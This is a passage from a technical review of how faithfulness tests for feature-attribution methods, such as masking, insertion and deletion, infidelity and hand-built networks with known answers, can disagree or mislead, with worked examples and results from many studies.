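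Masking two features reverses the result. Masking the top two Shapley features causes a drop of 0.6, and masking the bottom two causes a drop of 0.2. Under the leave-one-out ranking, masking the bottom two now causes the larger drop. Over the whole curve, the mean gap between low-first and high-first masking is 0.067 for the Shapley ranking and −0.067 for the leave-one-out ranking. The full curve favours the better attribution only narrowly, and a test at a single mask size can favour either.

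More copies make the problem worse. If four features shared the 0.6 in the same way, each would have a Shapley value of 0.15 and rank below $c$, and masking any three of them would change nothing. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives a natural example, the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the three adjectives leaves the prediction unchanged. Using a generator to fill masked features with plausible values doesn't help if $a$ and $b$ always agree in real data, because the generator will restore a masked $a$ from $b$.

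A tester can look for such cases by measuring the interaction between two features:

$$I_{ab}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus a})-f(x_{\setminus b})+f(x_{\setminus ab})$$

The subscripts show which features are masked. Here $I_{ab}=0.9-0.9-0.9+0.3=-0.6$, and a negative value means that the features can substitute for each other. For the hypothetical loan applicant's missed payment and high debt, where masking either one removes the whole joint effect, the interaction is +2. Single-feature masking therefore understates redundant features and counts the joint effect of complementary ones twice. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, but testing only the ten highest-ranked patches reduces this to 45. The tester can then mask strongly interacting patches together.

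*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common inside neural networks, which is one reason developers can delete many of a network's weights without much loss of performance. *TempShap* (2026) tested forecasting models by replacing parts of the input with averages, in order of importance, and recording how performance fell. As expected, on weather data with redundant measurements, performance levelled off under a leave-one-out ranking but kept falling under a Shapley-type ranking, while on a dataset with one dominant feature, the methods nearly tied.

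### Attributions that repeat the test

If an attribution method masks features in the same way as the test, a good score may show little more than that the two calculations match. Occlusion, for example, scores each word by the change in output when that word is removed, and Zhou and Shah prove that it gets the best possible score on two tests that also remove one word at a time. When they scored rankings by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which involves removing and restoring many words, Occlusion got 0.469, well behind LIME at 0.649 and SHAP at 0.578.

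They also searched directly for the word ranking that scores best on this combined measure, and reached 0.720. They consider such a ranking a legitimate explanation because it also did well on average on other measures and in tests with known answers. Their defence depends on those other results, since a search that works guarantees a high score on the measure it targets. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can also inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing its predictions or explanations.

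Some checks are circular. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers sometimes test whether the attributions add up to the model's output minus the baseline output, but methods built to satisfy this rule "pass trivially". In the three-feature example, an attribution that gave all 0.8 to $c$ would also pass.

The choice of fill can also favour one attribution method over another. Suppose a linear model's score is $x_1+3x_2$ and the input is $(6,1)$. Setting a feature to zero changes the score by 6 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 instead changes it by an average of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Gradient times input ranks $x_1$ first, so it looks better with zero fill, while the plain gradient ranks $x_2$ first and looks better with noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version for linear models, in which zero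 fill favours gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion, while noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

Picard and colleagues compared over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking varied greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images. They propose filling with an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros, which makes the image neutral for that network. This leaves the tester less freedom to pick a convenient fill, but an attribution method that used the same image as its baseline would regain the advantage of matching the fill.

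*DECAF* (You, 2026) compares attribution methods on two tests. One of them repeats the patch deletion that KernelSHAP uses to compute its values. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the measured effects. DECAF is the paper's own method. DeepLIFT traces differences from a baseline back through the network.

| Method | Synthetic birds, parts replaced | ImageNet, patches deleted as in KernelSHAP |
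| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 0.299 | 0.447 |
| DECAF | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |

KernelSHAP came first when the test deleted features the same way KernelSHAP does, but only tied with RISE when the test deleted them differently. The shared deletion method may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also used different images, and DeepLIFT's correlation was lower on the bird images too, by almost as much as KernelSHAP's.

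A comparison of attribution methods is fairer if it uses a fill that none of the methods used, or reports results for several fills side by side. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the second approach, using two kinds of perturbation to score a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. The second fill shows whether the result depends on the first, but the method is still scored on the curves it optimises.

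### Reaching the same answer by another route

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) found that when a ranking is optimised for the insertion score, the model can recover its original answer on the masked image through internal features other than those behind the original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting.

The EQO method learns five masks that keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the image. It adjusts each mask by gradient descent to raise the class score, places each smaller region inside the next larger one, and averages the masks into an attribution map. A mask can mix a pixel with the fill colour instead of keeping or removing it completely.

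Zhang and McMillan first checked whether EQO could produce an answer from an image with no evidence in it:

1. Start with an all-black image.
2. Choose a class other than the one the network predicts for that image, and run the attribution method to raise the chosen class.
3. Apply the finished mask and run the network again.
4. Count a failure if the network's top answer is now the chosen class. Repeat for all 999 other classes.

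EQO failed for 92.8 to 100 percent of classes on five convolutional networks, and for 99.5 percent on a vision transformer. The image was black and the fill was another plain colour, so the mask could form a pattern by mixing the two. The network then responded to that pattern, much as a retrained network responds to mask leakage.

The second diagnostic looks inside the network. Zhang and McMillan took the original image and switched off channels (feature maps) in a late layer one by one, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered the predicted class's probability most. They stopped when the probability had halved. With the same channels off, they reran the insertion test and calculated

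$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with these channels off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

A high $\rho$ means the model's predictions on the masked images hardly depended on the channels that had supported the original prediction. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. ClipGrad is a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image.

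| Attribution | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | $\rho$ (low is good) | Black-input failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not reported |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |

Across this network and a VGG16, the other methods in the main comparison had $\rho$ between 0.357 and 0.458. On the VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged, so the number of channels doesn't explain the drop.

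Saturation could explain part of EQO's high $\rho$, however, because EQO raises the score before the softmax, while $\rho$ uses probabilities. Separate evidence comes from the internal activations, whose squared distance from the original activations along the insertion curve was about three times as large for EQO as for Grad-CAM++. The black-input result is harder to dismiss, because a black image has no original evidence to recover.

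One diagnostic isn't enough to establish that an attribution is faithful. On the VGG16, a weaker variant of ClipGrad had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 but failed the black-input test for 95.2 percent of classes. A version of $\rho$ for the vision transformer, which masks image patches instead of channels, didn't separate EQO from two established methods. EQO had the best insertion score in every setting but also the worst deletion score, apart from one tie, so reporting only insertion would have hidden the problem.

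### Predicting the size of an effect but not its direction

Researchers can also change a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's activations as a long list of learned features. Most of these are zero for any given text, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP values for such features predict what happens when the features are changed.

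They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with 32,768 features from one layer. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to judge the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then computed SHAP values for the probe and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Next, they steered the language model by raising one feature at a time and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table shows rank correlations across 116 features.

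| Attribution | Size of the steering effect | Direction of the steering effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP moderately predicted the size of the effect but not its direction, while the probe's own weights did the reverse. Only two of the results, 0.256 and 0.410, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The arithmetic of SHAP explains much of this. For a linear probe, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

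$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ its average in the background data. Suppose $w_j=0.5$, the average activation is 1.1 in the test sentences, and $\mu_j=1.3$. The averaged SHAP value is −0.1, but raising the feature still raises the probe's score. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between their averages is largely an accident of sampling, and so is its sign.

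Some of the 0.256 correlation with size could also reflect the scale of the activations. SHAP values tend to be larger for features whose activations vary more, and the researchers steered features more strongly when their natural activations were larger.

SHAP values for single sentences predicted the direction of effects somewhat better than averaged values did. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time, the single-sentence values had an average correlation of 0.144 with the signed effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values. The single-sentence values had no clear advantage in predicting the size of the effects.

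A faithfulness test should compute two rank correlations, one between $|\phi_i|$ and $|\Delta_i|$ and one between $\phi_i$ and $\Delta_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is its effect. If the attributions are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 and the effects are −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, the first correlation is 1 and the second is −1. A distance shift would miss the reversed signs. The edit must also match what the attribution measures, since adding to a feature and returning it to its background average can have opposite effects.

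You's experiments show that the size of an effect can be a poor guide to a model's behavior. Across 30 image classifiers, the total size of the responses had almost no correlation (−0.036) with how often the models swapped their answers when the background changed. A measure of the responses that opposed the final effect had a correlation of 0.961 with how often they swapped.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text of the reviews, using 100 pairs for each kind of edit. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP gave a changed feature a higher score than an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a review's only sentiment word, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance. They conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. The added clause's position may matter too, because they always put it at the end and read the activations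 at the last token.

### Networks with known answers

When an attribution and a masking test disagree on an ordinary network, nobody knows which is wrong. Training a network on artificial data with known clues doesn't settle it, because the network may ignore some of the clues. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance when only the central shapes remained, so it had learned to use only the shapes at the edge.

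They therefore set the weights by hand. One of their networks takes an image with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and outputs the most common patch colour. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the totals. This design determines the correct attribution, which is positive for pixels of the most common colour, negative for pixels of the other three and zero for the background.

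Comparing attributions with this answer shows their errors. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated Gradients met the researchers' threshold when its baseline was the true background colour, but failed when the baseline was black, which looks almost identical to that colour.

The researchers also built in unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours, a common weakness of trained networks. One of these colours was black, which they used as the fill for insertion and deletion. The table ranks five of the eight methods tested, with 1 as the best. The first column uses the known positive pixels. IBA finds important regions by limiting the information that passes through a hidden layer.

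| Attribution method | Known answer | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients was nearly the worst method when judged against the known answer, but the best on both masking tests, insertion and deletion. Circularity probably contributed, because the main text gives black as both the masking colour and the method's baseline, though an appendix lists the baseline as the true background colour. IBA did well against the known answer but failed both masking tests. Across all eight methods, the ranking by the known answer had a correlation of 0.02 with the insertion ranking and 0.47 with the deletion ranking.

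A second network counts white pixels on a black background, so black is a neutral fill. For this network, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98. The scoring method partly explains this agreement, because the researchers adapted the score to count the white pixels found at each step, which is almost the known answer. When they removed the unpredictable responses from the colour network, the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.61. These figures are uncertain because they are based on only eight methods, but they suggest that unfamiliar colours weren't the only problem.

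Hand-built networks are simpler than trained ones, so success on them doesn't prove that a method is faithful elsewhere. They are most useful for finding faults:

1. Compare the attribution with the known answer. A mismatch means the attribution or its baseline is wrong.
2. Run the masking test on the known answer itself, as if it were an attribution. A poor score means the test is wrong.
3. Change only the test's fill, then only the attribution's baseline, to see which one causes the error.

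The same procedure works for redundancy, because a small network can compute $\max(a,b)$ exactly as $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. In the three-feature example, the exact Shapley ranking fails when the tester masks one feature and passes when the tester masks two. The attribution is the same both times, so the mask size causes the failure.

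## Whether different tests agree and how to check a score

Most trained models have no known correct attribution, so researchers can only check whether a test gives consistent results and whether different tests agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) with statistics that psychologists use to check exams and questionnaires.

They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They also scored an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the network. On each of the 10,000 test images, they masked up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the highest attributions in one run and the lowest in another, and averaged the fall in the predicted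 class's probability. They also masked pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's effect with its attribution. They ran each test with two fills for the masked pixels, the average colour and random colours.

The analogy with psychology treats each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods. It leads to three measures:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image.
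- Inter-method reliability is high if the methods all do well on the same images and badly on the same images.
- Internal consistency is high if different tests give the same map similar scores.

For inter-rater reliability, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The table shows alpha for the four attribution methods, excluding the edge detector.

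| Test | Average colour | Random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-first masking, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Low-first masking, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Masking single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even with the edge detector included, the highest alpha was only 0.48. A low alpha may mean that the test is noisy, but it could also mean that the most faithful method really differs between images, for example SHAP on ships and plain gradients on frogs. Either way, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image.

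High-first and low-first masking also ranked the methods very differently. In high-first masking, gradient times input came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. In low-first masking, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the edge detector beat SHAP even though an edge map contains no information about the network. Gradient times input came last.

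Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. Edge maps give their lowest values to large areas of flat colour, and repainting those areas removes little from the image. SHAP and gradient times input produce negative values, so masking the lowest values first began with pixels that counted against the class. Removing those pixels should raise the class's probability, but for 59 percent of the images it was already above 0.99 and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where the probability was 0.8 or less, SHAP and gradient times input both beat random masking.

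For SHAP, the falls in probability from high-first and low-first masking had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large fall is good in high-first masking and bad in low-first masking, so the two tests tended to disagree, with SHAP doing well in one order on the images where it did badly in the other. This is probably because some images lose their label whichever pixels change. Subtracting one fall from the other for each image removes much of this effect.

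The experiment covered one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it only to illustrate that such tests can be unreliable. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) later found that noise disturbed the rankings from faithfulness tests more than those from tests of other qualities.

### Filling the gaps with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, attribute much of the inconsistency to the masking operator and propose a new one, Adversarial Information Masking. It works as follows:

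1. Add a little random noise to the input.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely, staying within a fixed distance of the original. Repeat this ten times to get an adversarial copy, $x^{\text{adv}}$.
3. Rank the features by attribution and copy the adversarial values into the selected ones, where the mask $M$ is 1 for a selected feature and 0 for the rest:
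$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x^{\text{adv}}$$
4. Measure the model's accuracy with up to 50 percent of the features replaced, in high-first and low-first order.

The researchers chose the distance so that replacing every feature lowered accuracy to chance. They compared AIM with replacing features with zeros and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation, using images, audio and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

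The first check on each operator measures the gap between the low-first and high-first curves for a random attribution, which should be zero. The second ranks the attribution methods separately by each masking order and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The gaps in the table are averages over nine combinations of image dataset and network. SmoothGrad-CAM++ averages a variant of Grad-CAM over noisy copies of the image.

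| Result | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap for Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| Gap for SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.536 |
| Gap for random attribution | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Most consistent rankings, out of 48 configurations of all data types | 30 | 10 | 8 |

On images, SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first under AIM, while Grad-CAM ranked first under interpolation and zeros. But the lead under AIM was only 0.005, and each method's gap had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across datasets and networks. Without a paired comparison, these rankings aren't good evidence that the choice of operator changes which of the two methods ranks higher.

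The random gap can't detect most problems with an operator, because random rankings have an expected gap of zero whenever both directions use the same operator, however strange the masked inputs are. A clear gap, such as the 0.126 from masking stretches of time in EEG with zeros, suggests too few random rankings or a difference in how the two directions select features. Masking images with zeros gave almost no random gap, yet the high-first and low-first rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine configurations.

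AIM's lead in ranking consistency came mostly from audio and EEG. On ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent for all three networks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency doesn't guarantee an unbiased test.

A more basic objection is that adversarial values test how sensitive the model is to a feature, not what happens when the feature is absent. In the linear model with the score $x_1+3x_2$ and the input $(6,1)$, zero fill makes $x_1$ look more important. An adversarial step of 0.1 makes $x_2$ look more important, because it lowers the score by 0.1 through $x_1$ and 0.3 through $x_2$. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a perturbation strong enough to lower accuracy to chance eliminates the predictive information, but a small adversarial change can fool a network while leaving the black cat's fur plainly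 visible.

This choice affected their results for audio spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequencies over time. Under AIM, ranking by the signed gradient gave a gap of 0.003, while ranking by its absolute value gave 0.427. An adversarial step can use a large negative gradient as easily as a large positive one, so changing either end of the signed ranking does similar damage. The near-zero gap therefore mostly follows from how AIM works and is weak evidence against the signed gradient. AIM doesn't always favour gradients, though. On images, where the researchers used absolute values, plain gradients had a gap of 0.362, well below Grad-CAM's.

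### Beating random selections under two fills

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random selections from the same text:

1. Keep the 20 percent of tokens with the highest attributions, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Compute the share of the prediction that survives. If $s(x)$ is the original score, $s(r)$ the score with only the selected tokens intact and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty text, this share is
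$$\frac{s(r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$
3. Do the same with 50 random selections of equal size.
4. Report the win rate, the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats. Chance is 50 percent.

In their example, a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept and 0.50 for an empty text. The share retained is $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)=0.22/0.28=0.79$. If this beats 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92 percent.

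The randomization test also gives a p-value, which is the number of random selections that did at least as well, plus 1, divided by 51. If four selections did at least as well, the p-value is $5/51=0.098$, so even a win rate of 92 percent on one text misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Averaging over 500 texts, as the researchers did for each dataset, makes much smaller leads detectable.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using two attribution methods, the gradient and attention (the weights that a model uses to combine information from different tokens). They also used two fills, deletion, which closes up the text, and retrieval infill, which inserts passages from other examples after filtering out words that reveal the label. The table shows some of the win rates.

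| Model and task | Attribution | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looked slightly better than the gradient when the test used deletion, but worse than random when it used infill. On long reviews, attention had a higher win rate with infill than with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review badly damages the text, while infill preserves its length. These cases are extreme, but across 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median difference between deletion and infill for attention was only 1.7 points.

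With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 percent against the random baseline, and 14 of those 18 used the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty call these combinations "anti-faithful", but nine of them were within five points of 50. The margins of error they published for other combinations were as large as 5.5 points, so many of the nine may not differ from chance.

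The share of tokens kept and the wording of the prompt also changed the results. With GPT-2 on German texts, the gradient beat attention when the test kept 10 percent of the tokens (54.5 against 47.2 percent), but attention won when the test kept half (66.6 against 42.0). On English sentence pairs, changing the prompt raised the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 from 14.7 to 68.6 percent. With either prompt, GPT-2 answered only about a third of those questions correctly, roughly what guessing among three possible answers would achieve.

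Agreement between fills, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as strong evidence that an attribution is faithful, reduces the chance that one odd fill caused the result. But both of their fills keep the top tokens and change the rest, so they test only whether those tokens are enough to support the prediction. Removing the top tokens could give a different result. The random selections also match the explanation only in the number of tokens. If an attribution picks a continuous phrase, random tokens scattered through the text may do worse just because they are less readable.

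### Sampling noise in the score

A test can also disagree with itself when someone runs it twice. Infidelity, a measure that tests the sizes of attributions as well as their order, has this problem. It applies random changes $I$ to the input and compares the predicted change in score with the actual one:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower score is better. The expectation covers all possible random changes, but the tester can only try a sample of them. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, calculated the resulting uncertainty on photographs of skin lesions, using samples of 20 to 640 changes. The attribution methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The calculation understated the uncertainty because every sample came from the same pool of 640 changes.

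They propose a measure that needs no random sampling. It starts from ordinary high-first and low-first masking, which can misjudge attributions like the gradient. Suppose raising a feature raises the class score, so its gradient is positive, and the feature's value happens to be below average. Replacing it with the average raises the score, exactly as the gradient predicts, but high-first masking rewards only falls. Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects this with two signs:

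$$\mathrm{DPC}_i=\operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\Delta s_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the feature and $\Delta s_i$ is the resulting change in the score. The product is positive whenever the score moves in the direction the attribution predicts.

For a linear model, the gradient exactly describes how the score responds to small changes. Its rating under ordinary masking was still about as low as that of a random attribution, while its rating under DPC was well above those of the other methods. On the skin-lesion images, DPC needed 40 model evaluations per input instead of 640, and the median running time fell from 5,714 to 577 seconds. The improvement in ratings was smaller on images than on credit records. Each masking step on an image changes many pixels at once, and summing their attributions before taking the sign can mix opposite directions.

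DPC is deterministic, which Iselborn and colleagues give as a reason to trust it, but determinism only rules out sampling noise. Its scores still depend on the replacement values, and it can still create out-of-distribution inputs. DPC and ordinary masking also give high scores to different kinds of attribution. On the credit records, DPC often rated a version of SHAP below random for a linear model, although ordinary masking favoured it.

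### Measurement error or an unfinished definition

Tomsett and colleagues treated different tests as instruments for measuring one underlying quantity, so low agreement meant that the instruments were unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement has another source. "Faithfulness" requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but it leaves open exactly what the explanation claims. A formal test has to fill this in with three choices:

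- The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets beside the original.
- The assessment rule determines which change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation rule combines the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when the selected features are removed, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those features are kept, and a smaller drop is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can conflict, using a model with four yes-or-no features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, 7 with only $b$ and $c$, 6 with only $c$ and $d$, 5 with only $a$ and $d$, and 1 with only $a$ and $b$.

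An explanation that selects $b$ and $c$ has a sufficiency of $20-7=13$ and a comprehensiveness of $20-5=15$. One that selects $c$ and $d$ has a sufficiency of $20-6=14$ and a comprehensiveness of $20-1=19$. The first explanation is better on sufficiency, which should be low, but the second is better on comprehensiveness, which should be high. The table adds a third attribution and the infidelity of all three, calculated by removing one feature at a time.

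| Attributions of $a,b,c,d$ | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | $a,b$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | $b,c$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | $c,d$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The attribution in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it scores worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The calculation involves no sampling, and the model accepts every combination of features, so better measurement can't remove the disagreement between the measures.

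These choices can affect the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4 points, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

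Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in general, because the notice would leave out redundant problems. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a refusal notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but doesn't settle how to divide joint effects among the factors.

Scores can also differ because of measurement error. Infidelity scores from two samples of random changes estimate the same quantity, so a difference between them is an error that larger samples will shrink. The choice of fill can either introduce error or change the question being tested. If a tester wants the model's average output over plausible values, a zero fill can be treated as a poor estimate of that average. Comparing a refused applicant with a different approved applicant, however, changes the question.

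Agreement statistics alone often can't show whether tests disagree because of sampling noise or because they measure different things. In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison on models that interpret documents, infidelity's ranking of explanation methods had no correlation with the rankings from other faithfulness measures. This could be due to noise, or to infidelity testing the sizes of attributions while many other measures use only their order. Repeating infidelity with new samples would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

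*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) evaluates tests by their diagnosticity, or how often they rate an explanation known to be faithful as more faithful than one known to be unfaithful. This can identify a test that hardly works. It can't show whether sufficiency or comprehensiveness is the better test if both separate bad explanations from good ones but rank the good ones differently.

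### Checks on a reported score

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing a score with the best ranking that a direct search can find, in addition to a random baseline. If random rankings score 0.20, the best ranking found scores 0.60 and an attribution scores 0.50, the attribution achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. If the best ranking scores only 0.22, the test can hardly distinguish good attributions from bad ones.

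Sarpong and Commey describe a check that replaces the network's weights with random values and recomputes the attribution. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that suppresses negative signals, produces similar-looking maps before and after this change. Its maps therefore can't be strong evidence of what a particular network learned, even if they score well on a masking test.

Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking varies greatly with the fill, so researchers can also choose a fill that gives a flattering result. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for image networks, limits this freedom. It names the average colour as its main fill in advance, then repeats the test with a blurred fill on the same 1,000 images and attribution maps.

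| Check | What the tester does | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | States beforehand what the attribution claims about the model | The test measures that claim |
| Random rankings | Repeats the test with many random rankings, using the same fill and patch size | The attribution clearly beats them |
| Best ranking | Searches for the order with the best possible score | The best order is far above random, and the attribution comes close to it |
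| Dependence on the model | Scores an edge map, and recomputes the attribution with random weights | The attribution beats the edge map and changes with the weights |
| Masking order | Masks from the top of the ranking and from the bottom | The attribution beats random rankings in both directions |
| Fill | Chooses a main fill in advance and repeats the test with another | The conclusion stays the same |
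| Mask size | Reports the results for several sizes | The conclusion doesn't depend on one size |
| Uncertainty | Compares methods on the same inputs and repeats any random sampling | The lead is larger than its margin of error |
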